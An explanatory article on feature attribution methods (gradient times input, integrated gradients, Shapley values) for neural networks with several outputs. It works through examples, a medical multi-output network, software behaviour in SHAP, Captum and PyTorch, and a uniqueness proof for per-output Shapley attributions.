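# Feature attribution for models with several outputs

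## Models with several outputs and the scores that explain them

A multi-output model returns several numbers for one input. An object detector, for instance, returns the class of an object and the coordinates of a box around it. The usual notation is f(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)), where x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the list of input features and m is the number of outputs. Feature attribution methods explain a prediction by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a chosen number. The sign of the score shows whether the feature pushed that number up or down. Most of these methods are defined only for a single output, so applying them to a multi-output model takes an extra step.

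### A network that predicts age, metabolic risk and sex

In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) trained a multi-output network on 15,931 samples of medical data. They started from 75 input variables, mostly blood measurements such as metabolites, lipids and markers of inflammation, and dropped some that correlated strongly with others. The network predicts a person's age in years, metabolic risk score (MetSCORE) and sex.

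MetSCORE is itself the output of an earlier model. Gil-Redondo, Conde and colleagues built it in *MetSCORE* (2024) from metabolites and lipoproteins in blood serum to estimate the risk of metabolic syndrome. Under the definition they used, the syndrome is diabetes together with at least two of obesity, abnormal blood lipids and high blood pressure. A randomly chosen patient with the syndrome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it about 94 percent of the time. The sex output is a logit, which can be any real number z. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50 percent and a logit of 2 to about 88 percent.

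The inputs first pass through layers that all three outputs share. This common part is the trunk, and it turns the measurements into a list of hidden features h(x). A head is the last part of the network, which produces one output or a group of outputs from those hidden features. The network of Biccari and colleagues has two heads for its three outputs, since age and MetSCORE come out of one head together and sex comes out of the other. Both heads are linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the hidden features plus a constant:

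fₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

The three outputs therefore differ only in their weights wₖ and constants bₖ. Training minimised the unweighted sum of the three prediction errors, so all three tasks influenced the trunk's parameters.

A head here is the output part of a model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a prediction head. Swapping it gives the same transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a different task. Attention heads are separate components in the transformer's trunk that pass information between positions in a text. The two meanings are easy to confuse because attribution research uses both. For example, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes Shapley values, a kind of attribution defined below, for attention heads that serve as the input features of a small classifier.

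Trunks with several heads are common. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the traditional layout for image networks with several tasks. Many large language models now have it too. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained to predict several future tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

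### Three ways to compute an attribution

A made-up model with two features can show how the main methods work. Its output is f₁(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂, which equals 6 at the input (1, 1). The term 2x₁x₂ is an interaction between the features, and it is zero if either feature is zero.

Gradient times input is the cheapest of the three methods. It multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

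φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The slope alone measures sensitivity to small changes, and multiplying it by the input gives something closer to a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10 whatever the amounts, so the second investment ranks higher. If someone puts 100 into the first investment and 1 into the second, the products are 105 and 10, and the first ranks higher.

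In the invented model, the slopes at (1, 1) are 4 + 2x₂ = 6 and 2x₁ = 2, so the attributions are 6 and 2. They add up to 8, although the output is 6, because the interaction counts in full for both features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the attributions add up to the output only for linear models. Flat regions cause a different problem. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, and so is the attribution, even though x is the only feature that could account for the output.

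Their remedy is integrated gradients. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input against which to measure contributions, and it averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the function with the flat region and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in the output. For the invented model with baseline (0, 0), the average slopes are 5 and 1, so the attributions are 5 and 1. They add up to 6, the prediction minus the baseline prediction. In general, integrated gradients attributions add up to this difference, apart from the error in approximating the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 evaluations of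 the network for the approximation.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For an image, the baseline can be a black picture. In the blood network, which takes standardised measurements, an input of all zeros represents a person who is average on every measurement. The scores depend on which baseline is chosen. Sarpong and Commey work through the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline.

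The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In attribution the features are the players. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known, minus its output when none are. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, one reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what feature i adds when its turn comes.

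For two features this takes a few lines. In the invented model, give any unknown feature its baseline value of 0. Then v of the empty set is 0, v({1}) = 4, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 6. If x₁ comes first it adds 4, and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ comes first it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 6. The averages are

φ₁ = ½ · 4 + ½ · 6 = 5

φ₂ = ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1

These Shapley values equal the integrated gradients, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the entire change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each feature, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the minimum at 0.

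Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule for dividing v satisfies the following four axioms, and that rule is the formula above.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features receive the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
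- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution in it is the sum of its attributions in those two.

The axioms constrain v, but v can be defined for a model in more than one way. The calculation above filled in unknown features from a baseline input. Biccari and colleagues instead define v(S) as the model's average output over the data, given the known feature values, so their baseline is the average prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows how much the choice of definition can change the scores. In one example, the output is y² and the model ignores a second feature, x. In the data, x is 5 only in a rare case where y is also 5, so knowing that x is 5 reveals y. The averaging definition gives x half the credit, while the baseline definition gives it none.

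Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because 75 features have about 4 × 10²² subsets. Biccari and colleagues used DeepExplainer, an approximation for neural networks, with 100 training samples as the background data.

### The target and the attribution table

Each of the three formulas treats f(x) as one number, called the target. If a model has three outputs, ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ is a list of three slopes and the bracket in the Shapley formula is a list of three differences, so neither formula gives a single score per feature until someone picks an output. The original definitions include this choice. Ancona and colleagues fix a target neuron c in a network with many outputs before defining anything else, and Sundararajan and Najmi model a classifier as a function that returns the score of one class.

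In Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, users set an argument named "target" to choose which output to explain. According to Captum's *FAQ*, this argument selects a single value in the output for each example. The user passes 0, 1 or 2 for a three-class model and can omit the argument if the model returns only one number. The *FAQ* also describes a workaround for models with larger outputs, in which the user wraps the model in a function that sums several outputs and then explains the sum. Explaining one output or one sum can hide features that matter to the model's other predictions.

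The alternative is to repeat the calculation for every output and keep all the results. The attribution table has one row per feature and one column per output, and the entry in row i and column k is the contribution of feature i to output k. Suppose the invented model has a second output, f₂(x₁, x₂) = 3x₂. Its Shapley values at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) are 0 and 3, and the full table is:

| Feature | Output f₁ | Output f₂ |
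|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 |
| Sum (prediction minus baseline prediction) | 6 | 3 |

Efficiency applies to each column separately. No such rule applies to the rows, and the entries in a row may not even share a unit. For the blood network, the age column is in years, the MetSCORE column is in points and the sex column is in logits.

A table of this kind describes one input, so a dataset yields one table per example. *SHAP Values for Multi-Output Regression Models* (coryroyce, 2021), a tutorial for the software package SHAP, trains a network with ten features and five outputs, which gives 50 attributions per example. The tutorial stores the attributions by output, with a separate baseline prediction for each output, and a drop-down menu lets the user view one column at a time.

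### Four ways in which outputs are coupled

The columns are calculated separately, but the outputs may be coupled, which means they are linked by a shared trunk, by a constraint, by one output feeding another, or by statistical dependence. A model can have several of these links at once.

A phone camera that finds a face and also judges whether the person is smiling may use one trunk for both. If a shadow obscures the face, the trunk's hidden features suffer and both outputs can go wrong together. With linear heads, as in the blood network, the link is visible in the slopes:

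∂fₖ(x)/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · ∂hⱼ(x)/∂xᵢ

The slopes of the hidden features hⱼ are the same for every output, and only the weights wₖⱼ differ between outputs. A measurement that changes none of the hidden features cannot affect the outputs for age, MetSCORE or sex.

A constraint links the output values directly. Consider a mail program that sorts a message into work, private or advertising with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. If the probability of work rises to 80 percent, the other two must lose ten points between them. Classifiers usually enforce this with the softmax function, which turns logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

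pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The language models that Teoh describes produce one logit for each token in their vocabulary and apply softmax to these logits. Every logit appears in the softmax denominator, so each probability depends on all of them.

Outputs can also form a chain. A navigation app might predict traffic speed and then use that prediction to estimate arrival time. In symbols, f₂(x) = g(x, f₁(x)), so a road closure can affect the arrival time both directly and through the predicted speed. Ordinary text generation works this way, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Parallel heads remove the chain. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) uses independent heads to predict several future tokens from the same trunk representation. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*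 (2025) points out that this breaks the strict chain rule of next-token prediction.

Statistical dependence affects how likely each combination of outcomes is. Suppose a forecast gives each of two neighbouring towns a 50 percent chance of rain. The chance of rain in both is 25 percent if their weather is independent, but 50 percent if it always rains in both or in neither. The separate forecasts are consistent with either figure, so a joint prediction is needed to determine which is right.

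A shared trunk alone does not provide such a joint prediction. *AdaMTP* (2026) states the usual assumption for parallel token heads, that future tokens are independent given the trunk's representation. If a sentence could continue equally well with "New York" or "Los Angeles", one head gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and the next does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Multiplying these gives "New Angeles" a probability of one quarter. The blood network has the same limitation. It returns an age and a MetSCORE for each person, but no estimate of how likely the two are to be wrong together.

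## What is lost when the outputs are reduced to one number first

The quickest way to explain a multi-output model is to turn its outputs into one number and attribute that number. This step is a reduction. People usually take a weighted sum of the outputs, the largest output, the training loss, or the squared length of the output vector, which is the sum of the squared outputs. These targets can rank the same features in opposite orders, as a small model shows:

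f₁(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

f₂(x₁, x₂) = −3x₁ + x₂

At the input (1, 1) the outputs are 4 and −2. With baseline (0, 0), x₁ contributes 3 to f₁ and −3 to f₂, while x₂ contributes 1 to each. Feature x₁ therefore has three times the influence of x₂ on both outputs. The Shapley values for the reduced targets are:

| Target | Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ + f₂ | What raises or lowers the total? | 0 | 2 |
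| f₁ − f₂ | What separates one output from the other? | 6 | 0 |
| max(f₁, f₂) | What raises or lowers the top score? | 3 | 1 |
| Squared error, if the true values are 4 and −2 | What made the prediction more or less accurate? | −18 | −2 |
| f₁² + f₂² | What moves the outputs away from zero, in any direction? | 18 | 2 |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives each output a fixed weight wₖ. The plain sum sets every weight to 1, and explaining a single output sets its weight to 1 and all others to 0. Let φᵢ(g) be the score of feature i when the target is g. Then

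φᵢ(w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ) = w₁φᵢ(f₁) + … + wₘφᵢ(fₘ)

This identity holds for any method that is linear in the model, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value. It holds for gradient times input because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. Integrated gradients averages those slopes along a line, and averaging preserves weighted sums. In the Shapley formula, the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the differences for the separate outputs, and the fraction multiplying it is the same for every output. The identity requires that all outputs share one baseline and that the weights do not change with the input.

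The right-hand side is row i of the attribution table multiplied by w. If T is the whole table, the scores for the weighted sum are Tw. For the plain sum in the example, this gives

x₁: 1 · 3 + 1 · (−3) = 0

x₂: 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2

The zero for x₁ is correct for this target, because x₁ cancels in the sum f₁ + f₂ = 2x₂, but it does not mean that the model ignores x₁. In the difference f₁ − f₂ = 6x₁, x₂ cancels instead. Other weights change the ranking. With weights (2, 1), both features score 3, and with weights (3, 1), x₁ scores 6 and x₂ scores 4.

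Any row of the table whose entries cancel when weighted by w gets a score of zero. For a model with five outputs, each row has five entries that can vary independently, and the weighted sum reduces them to one number. Taking absolute values of the final scores does not recover the lost row, because the entries have already cancelled.

The choice of units also sets the weights. Suppose a metabolite adds three years to the age that the blood network predicts and takes three points off the MetSCORE. Its score for the sum of the two outputs is 0. If the network gave age in months, the score would be 36 − 3 = 33. Biccari and colleagues say such scaling conventions act like preferences, because they determine how much each output counts even if nobody chose those weights deliberately.

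A deletion test will not reveal the loss if it measures the same sum. The test removes the highest-ranked features and measures how much the output changes. In the example, setting x₂ to 0 lowers the sum from 2 to 0, and setting x₁ to 0 leaves it at 2, so the ranking passes. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, recommends measuring the change in the same score that the attribution explains. This is a fair check of the method, but it does not check the choice of score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) likewise requires all the methods it compares on one model to explain the same function, so that differences in the target are not mistaken for differences in quality.

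### The largest output

For a classifier, the largest output is the score of the predicted class. Explaining it makes sense if the question is why the model gave this answer. But the outputs have to be on the same scale. In the blood network, comparing an age in years with a logit would be meaningless.

There are two ways to carry out this reduction. The usual one finds the largest output at the input and then explains that output, which amounts to picking one column of the attribution table. The other treats the maximum itself as the target. The two can disagree, because a different output may be the largest when some features are unknown. The previous section's model had outputs f₁ = 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = 3x₂, which equal 6 and 3 at (1, 1). Explaining f₁ gives Shapley values of 5 and 1. For the maximum, v({1}) = 4, v({2}) = 3 and v({1, 2}) = 6, so the values are

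φ₁ = ½ · 4 + ½ · 3 = 3.5

φ₂ = ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5

Feature x₂ gets a higher score because f₂ is the largest output when only x₂ is known. The scores 5 and 1 are the relevant ones for explaining the predicted class, but they leave out the 3 that x₂ contributes to f₂.

Picking the largest output separately for each example makes attributions hard to compare across examples. In the model with outputs f₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and f₂ = −3x₁ + x₂, the maximum equals 3|x₁| + x₂. The largest output is f₁ at (1, 1) and f₂ at (−1, 1). x₁ scores 3 in both cases, although it pushes the model towards a different answer in each. *Delta-Audit* (2025), a method for comparing the attributions of two versions of a model, avoids this problem by taking the class that one version predicts and explaining that class in both.

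### The training loss

The loss measures how far the prediction is from the truth, so attributing it shows which features made the prediction better or worse. A negative score means the feature reduced the error. Attributing the loss requires the true answer, and the scores change if that answer changes, even when the input and the prediction stay the same.

Squared error is a sum over outputs, so a feature that improves one prediction as much as it worsens another can score 0. In the example, the error is (f₁ − y₁)² + (f₂ − y₂)², where y₁ and y₂ are the true values. If these are 4 and −2, the prediction is exact. The error falls from 20 at the baseline to 0, and x₁ accounts for 18 of the 20. If the true values are instead 3 and 0, revealing x₁ alone changes the outputs from (0, 0) to (3, −3). This lowers the squared error on f₁ from 9 to 0 and raises the squared error on f₂ from 0 to 9,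 so x₁ scores 0.

Another weakness of loss gradients is that they tend to shrink as the prediction improves. Squared error is flat at its minimum, so gradient times input gives every feature a score of 0 when the prediction is exact. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, behaves similarly. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits contains the factor 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and only 0.01 when p is 0.99. The paper is about tracing predictions back to training documents, but attribution to input features starts from the same logit gradients.

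The factor is the same for all features, so it does not change their ranking within one prediction. It does affect sums of scores over many predictions, because confident, correct predictions add little to them. The negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), lacks this factor, so its slope does not shrink to zero.

Switching from a class score to the loss can also reorder the features within one prediction. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount contributes to the logit of the correct class but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, unchanged. Nguyen points out that two explanations of the same output may explain different scores, such as a logit, a probability or a loss, and wants every attribution labeled with the score it explains.

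SHAP can explain the log loss of tree models, and its documentation recommends this for breaking down a model's performance by feature. The notebook *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* applies it to a classifier trained on census data. Among the first ten people, the loss ranges from about 0.0005 to 1.76. For each person, the attributions plus a baseline loss add up to the actual loss, apart from rounding. The baseline depends on the person's true label, so it is not a single average prediction.

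### The squared length

Squaring the outputs before adding them prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. In the example, f₁² + f₂² = 18x₁² + 2x₂², so x₁ correctly ranks above x₂. But this sum is the squared length of the output vector, so it misses the effect of a feature that changes the vector's direction without changing its length.

Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, give an example based on polar coordinates:

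Y = (X₁ cos X₂, X₁ sin X₂)

For example, suppose a crane's arm has length X₁ and angle X₂, and the outputs give the position of its load. The length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the angle is uniformly distributed between 0 and π/2, and the two are independent.

They measure influence with the Sobol index, which describes a whole distribution of inputs instead of one prediction. For a single output Y, the index of Xᵢ is

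Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ is known and the other inputs vary. The index is thus the share of the output's variance that Xᵢ explains by itself. For each coordinate of the load, X₁ explains about 52 percent and X₂ about 36 percent. The remaining 12 percent comes from their interaction. The squared length is

X₁² cos² X₂ + X₁² sin² X₂ = X₁²

The load's distance from the crane does not depend on the angle X₂, because turning the crane moves the load without changing that distance. The angle drops out of the formula for the distance, so the loss does not come from a choice of weights. The plain sum of the coordinates does little better. The angle explains about 3 percent of the sum's variance, because turning the arm lowers one coordinate while raising the other.

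Their other example shows a subtler failure. The inputs X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the outputs are

Y₁ = X₁ + X₁X₂ + X₂

Y₂ = aX₁ + bX₁X₂ + X₂

Each input explains a third of the variance of Y₁. For Y₂ the shares are a²/(1 + a² + b²) and 1/(1 + a² + b²), so X₁ explains a² times as much as X₂ whatever the value of b. If a = 2, X₁ is four times as important for Y₂ and equally important for Y₁. One would expect it to rank first overall. Under the squared length, X₁ ranks at least as high as X₂ only if

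(a − 1)(a³ + a² + 5a + 5 − 4b) ≥ 0

With a = 2, the condition becomes 27 − 4b ≥ 0. When b exceeds 6.75, X₂ ranks first, although it is not the more important input for either output. Gamboa and colleagues call the region where X₁ ranks first "not very intuitive".

Squaring creates cross terms, which cause the reversal. Y₂² contains the product 2 · aX₁ · bX₁X₂ = 2abX₁²X₂. Averaged over X₁, this becomes 2abX₂, an effect of X₂ alone that neither output contains. The matching term for X₁ is 2bX₁, which is smaller when a is greater than 1. The reversal is slight. At a = 2 and b = 10, the variances that the two inputs explain differ by about 0.1 percent, compared with a fourfold difference in one of the outputs. Gamboa and colleagues use both examples to argue for an index that aggregates variances across outputs.

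### What common software does with several outputs

Some software reduces the outputs to one number without showing an error message. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* explains that requesting the gradient of several targets returns the gradient of their sum. In one of its examples, the targets are x² and 1/x, with x = 2. Their separate gradients are 4 and −0.25, and the joint request returns 3.75. For the model with outputs 3x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + x₂, the same request would return 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Users who want separate gradients have to compute a Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input.

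PyTorch is stricter when the output is a single vector. According to PyTorch's *torch.autograd.backward*, the user must supply a second vector, w in the notation above, to multiply the slopes by. Without it, the call fails with the message "grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs". A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs* gives the usual fixes, which are to supply a vector of ones or take the mean of the outputs first. Both sum the outputs with equal weights. In another thread, *Problem with shapes in autograd.grad*, a user who supplied ones expected a separate gradient for each output but received only one set.

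PyTorch can also sum outputs silently. According to its documentation, *torch.autograd.grad* returns the sum of the gradients of the outputs it receives. If a model returns its predictions as a list of single numbers, the function adds their gradients without requiring weights. Packages built on PyTorch may also sum the outputs for the user. According to metatrain's documentation, for instance, its gradient function uses the sum of all values when the target has more than one.

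Captum sums a model's outputs only if the user writes a wrapper to do it. In *How do we interpret a multivariate forecasting model with Captum?*, a forum user applied Captum to a model that forecasts several series, did not specify a target, and got a missing-target error.

SHAP computes separate attributions for each output. Its KernelExplainer, which estimates Shapley values for any function, returns an array whose last dimension runs over the outputs. Before version 0.45.0 it returned a list with one array per output, so older code that uses an index to select an output may now select an example instead. GradientExplainer also computes attributions for every output by default. The "ranked_outputs" option limits it to the top few, and it then also returns which outputs were selected for each example.

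Separate columns help only if the user looks at more than one. The tutorial by coryroyce plots the attributions for the first of five outputs and concludes that three features "have no influence on the model and could be dropped". The conclusion is probably right, because the artificial data use the same seven informative features for all five outputs, but the plot alone does not support it. Nixtla's forecasting library NeuralForecast also explains only the first output of a multi-output model by default, unless the user asks for others.

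### When one combination is the right target

Reducing the outputs to one number loses nothing relevant if a decision depends only on a known combination of the outputs and the number is that combination. Suppose a model predicts the revenue and the cost of an order, and a company accepts the order if revenue minus cost is high enough. If a feature raises both predictions by 40 euros, its score for the difference is 0. This is correct because the feature does not affect whether the company accepts the order.

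Language models offer a similar case. If the question is why a model prefers one token to another, the natural target is the difference between their logits. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same number, so

z₁ − z₂ = log(p₁/p₂)

The difference between a model's outputs for two tokens contains all the information in the output about the choice between them. *reward-lens* (2026) describes how researchers use this difference to attribute a prediction to a model's components, such as its attention layers. The full attribution is a table with a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the difference between two columns summarises it. For reward models, which give a text a single score for quality, the table has only one column. Researchers then attribute the difference in score between a preferred and a rejected text.

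*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that learns which internal parts of a language model matter for an output, compared the logit difference with cross-entropy and a soft measure of accuracy as training targets. The logit difference generally did best over ten tasks, though the standard evaluation also used logit differences, which probably favoured it. Explaining one logit alone would be a poorer choice for such comparisons because it ignores the competing tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a single logit back through a model, acknowledges that stopping at the logits misses components that work by suppression.

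Gamboa and colleagues also argue for condensing the results on practical grounds. As the number of outputs grows, estimating a separate index for each takes more computation, and the results become harder to interpret.

Reducing the outputs to one number first is harder to justify when the weights are uncertain or differ between users. One clinic might care mainly about predicted metabolic risk and another about predicted age. If the attribution method is linear, both can start from the same table of attributions for each output and apply their own weights. If they have only the scores for a sum, neither can recover the scores it needs.

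## A separate attribution for every output

The Shapley formula can compute a whole row of the attribution table at once. Let v(S) = (v₁(S), …, vₘ(S)) be the list of changes in all m outputs when the model is given the features in S. The formula averages the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) entry by entry to give the row for feature i.

The invented model with outputs f₁ = 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = 3x₂ needs four runs, one for each set of known features. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), they give

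v(∅) = (0, 0), v({1}) = (4, 0), v({2}) = (0, 3), v({1, 2}) = (6, 3)

If x₁ comes first, it adds (4, 0), and x₂ then adds (2, 3). Averaging these contributions with those from the reverse order gives (5, 0) for x₁ and (1, 3) for x₂, the two rows of the table.

Gradient times input computes the attributions for every output from the Jacobian at the input, while integrated gradients uses the Jacobian averaged along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

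In all three methods, each output's column depends only on that output. But in a network with a shared trunk, albumin might shape hidden features used to predict both age and MetSCORE, in which case perhaps a fair method should share some credit between the two columns.

### Shapley's axioms for several outputs

Biccari and colleagues proved in February 2026 that no method can do this and still satisfy Shapley's four axioms. They apply the axioms to lists of payoffs, with one payoff per output. Efficiency requires the features' payoffs for each output to add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. A feature counts as a null player only if it adds nothing to any output. Symmetry and additivity also compare whole lists.

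These conditions seem to allow mixing. In the invented model, x₁ has no effect on f₂, but it is not a null player because it affects f₁. The null player axiom therefore does not directly require a score of 0 for x₁ in the column of f₂. Symmetry is just as weak, since it applies only to features that match in every output.

The theorem shows that any rule satisfying all four axioms must calculate column k from vₖ alone, and that this column must contain the ordinary Shapley values of output k. The attribution table is therefore the only one that satisfies the axioms.

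### The proof

The idea is to isolate any credit that passes from one output to another and show that it is zero. Take a game g with a single payoff, and place it in output k of a larger game whose other outputs are always 0. Apply the rule to this larger game and look at the scores it gives in a different output, l. Call the score of feature i there Lᵢ(g). If the rule never mixes outputs, Lᵢ(g) is always 0. The axioms give L four properties:

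1. L is additive, because the rule is additive and L only picks out one entry of each list.
2. A feature that adds nothing to g gets Lᵢ(g) = 0. It adds nothing to the larger game either, so its whole list is zero.
3. Two features that add the same amounts to g get equal values of L, by symmetry.
4. The values Lᵢ(g) sum to 0 over all features. By efficiency they add up to the total payoff in output l, which is 0 because g was placed in output k.

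Now let g be a unanimity game, which has a set S of required features and equals 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a vault has two locks and two employees each hold the key to a different one. The vault opens only when both are present, and a third employee makes no difference.

A feature outside S adds nothing, so its L is 0 by the second property. Two features inside S are interchangeable, because adding one of them while the other is missing never produces the payoff. By the third property they all have the same L, say a. The fourth property then gives |S| · a = 0, so a = 0 and no credit leaks from a unanimity game. The same argument works if the payoff is any other amount d instead of 1.

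Every other game is a sum of unanimity games. To build the sum, start with the single features and give each set S an amount d(S), called its dividend. As *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains, this is the payoff of S minus the dividends of all smaller sets inside it:

d(S) = g(S) − Σ d(T), summed over all non-empty T inside S other than S itself

If a set C of features is present, only the unanimity games whose required features all lie in C contribute their dividends. These dividends add up to g(C) by construction. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) adds that this decomposition is unique.

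For output f₁ of the invented model, the payoffs are 4 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 6 for both. The dividends are 4, 0 and 6 − 4 − 0 = 2, which match the coefficients in 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the inputs in its set, so x₁ gets 4 + 1 = 5 and x₂ gets 1.

L is additive and equals zero for every unanimity game, so it equals zero for every game. Output k therefore contributes nothing to the attribution for output l.

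A game with m outputs is the sum of m games that each have payoffs in only one output. By additivity, the rule's attribution for the full game is the sum of its attributions for those m games, and only the game for output l contributes to column l. Within that column, the rule satisfies the four ordinary axioms, so by Shapley's 1953 theorem it is the Shapley value.

Biccari and colleagues state additivity in a slightly stronger form, which also requires that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant. The proof does not need this requirement, because the argument about unanimity games covers every payoff d.

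Two years earlier, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) gave a similar proof in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*. They converted class probabilities to lists of unrestricted numbers and derived a unique attribution for them, also using unanimity games with a list as the payoff. Their theorem names only linearity, symmetry and efficiency, which do not guarantee a unique attribution, because dividing the total equally among all features also satisfies them, even if some features do nothing. Their proof also needs the null player axiom, at the step that gives zero to features outside a unanimity game's coalition.

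### What the theorem leaves open

Biccari and colleagues conclude that any method with joint attributions across outputs must violate at least one axiom. Such methods are still possible, and the table below shows four rules that mix outputs, applied to the invented model. Each rule changes the scores for f₂ from their Shapley values of 0 and 3, and each breaks one axiom while satisfying the other three.

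| Rule for the scores of f₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Broken axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tenth of each feature's score for f₁ | 0.5 | 3.1 | Efficiency |
| Do the same, then subtract the excess in equal parts | 0.2 | 2.8 | Null player |
| Add a tenth of what each feature adds to f₁ in the order x₁, x₂, minus what it adds in the reverse order | −0.2 | 3.2 | Symmetry |
| Divide the total for f₂ in proportion to each feature's absolute scores over both outputs | 1.67 | 1.33 | Additivity |

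The first rule assigns a total of 3.6, although f₂ changes by only 3. The second corrects the total, but it would give −0.2 to a third feature that the model ignored. The third depends on the order in which someone happened to list the features. The fourth gives x₁ more than half of the credit for an output that x₁ does not affect, and in the blood network it would also have to add years to logits. It still looks the most reasonable of the four, and it might appeal to someone who wants every column to reflect an overall measure of importance.

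Additivity is the axiom most open to dispute. The other three are recognisable as fairness conditions, while additivity specifies how the scores of separate games should combine. Biccari and colleagues write that additivity plays a "particularly structural role" in the proof, and they present the theorem as conditional on the axioms. They also mention weaker forms of efficiency. One such form could require only that a weighted total over all outputs be correct, which would allow credit to move between columns at a rate set by the weights.

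Under the theorem, ordinary Shapley values can also explain a new target built from several outputs. For example, the product f₁f₂ in the invented model is 0 if either feature is unknown and 6 · 3 = 18 if both are known, so each feature gets 9. This calculation has a single payoff and satisfies all four axioms. The scores are new information, because in general the attributions of a product cannot be derived from the attributions of its factors. Such targets can also describe the dependence between outputs.

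The theorem only concerns how to divide a finished model's predictions. It does not imply that the outputs are independent inside the model. Training the blood network to predict sex changes its trunk, which can change its age predictions and therefore the age column.

### How much the attributions can change

Biccari and colleagues also give a bound on how far the scores can move when one model replaces another. Suppose two models f and g differ by at most ε in every output, for all inputs that occur in the data. Then for every feature i and output k,

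|φᵢ(fₖ) − φᵢ(gₖ)| ≤ 2ε

If two networks' age predictions never differ by more than half a year, each feature's score for age differs by at most one year between them. More generally, if the predictions never differ by more than ε, each score differs by at most 2ε, so a feature that scores more than 4ε higher than another in one network also scores higher in the other.

The proof uses the fact that a Shapley value is a weighted average of the amounts the feature adds to different sets, with weights that sum to 1. The value therefore cannot change by more than the largest change in any of these amounts. Each amount is a difference between two average predictions. Replacing f by g shifts each average by at most ε, so the difference shifts by at most 2ε.

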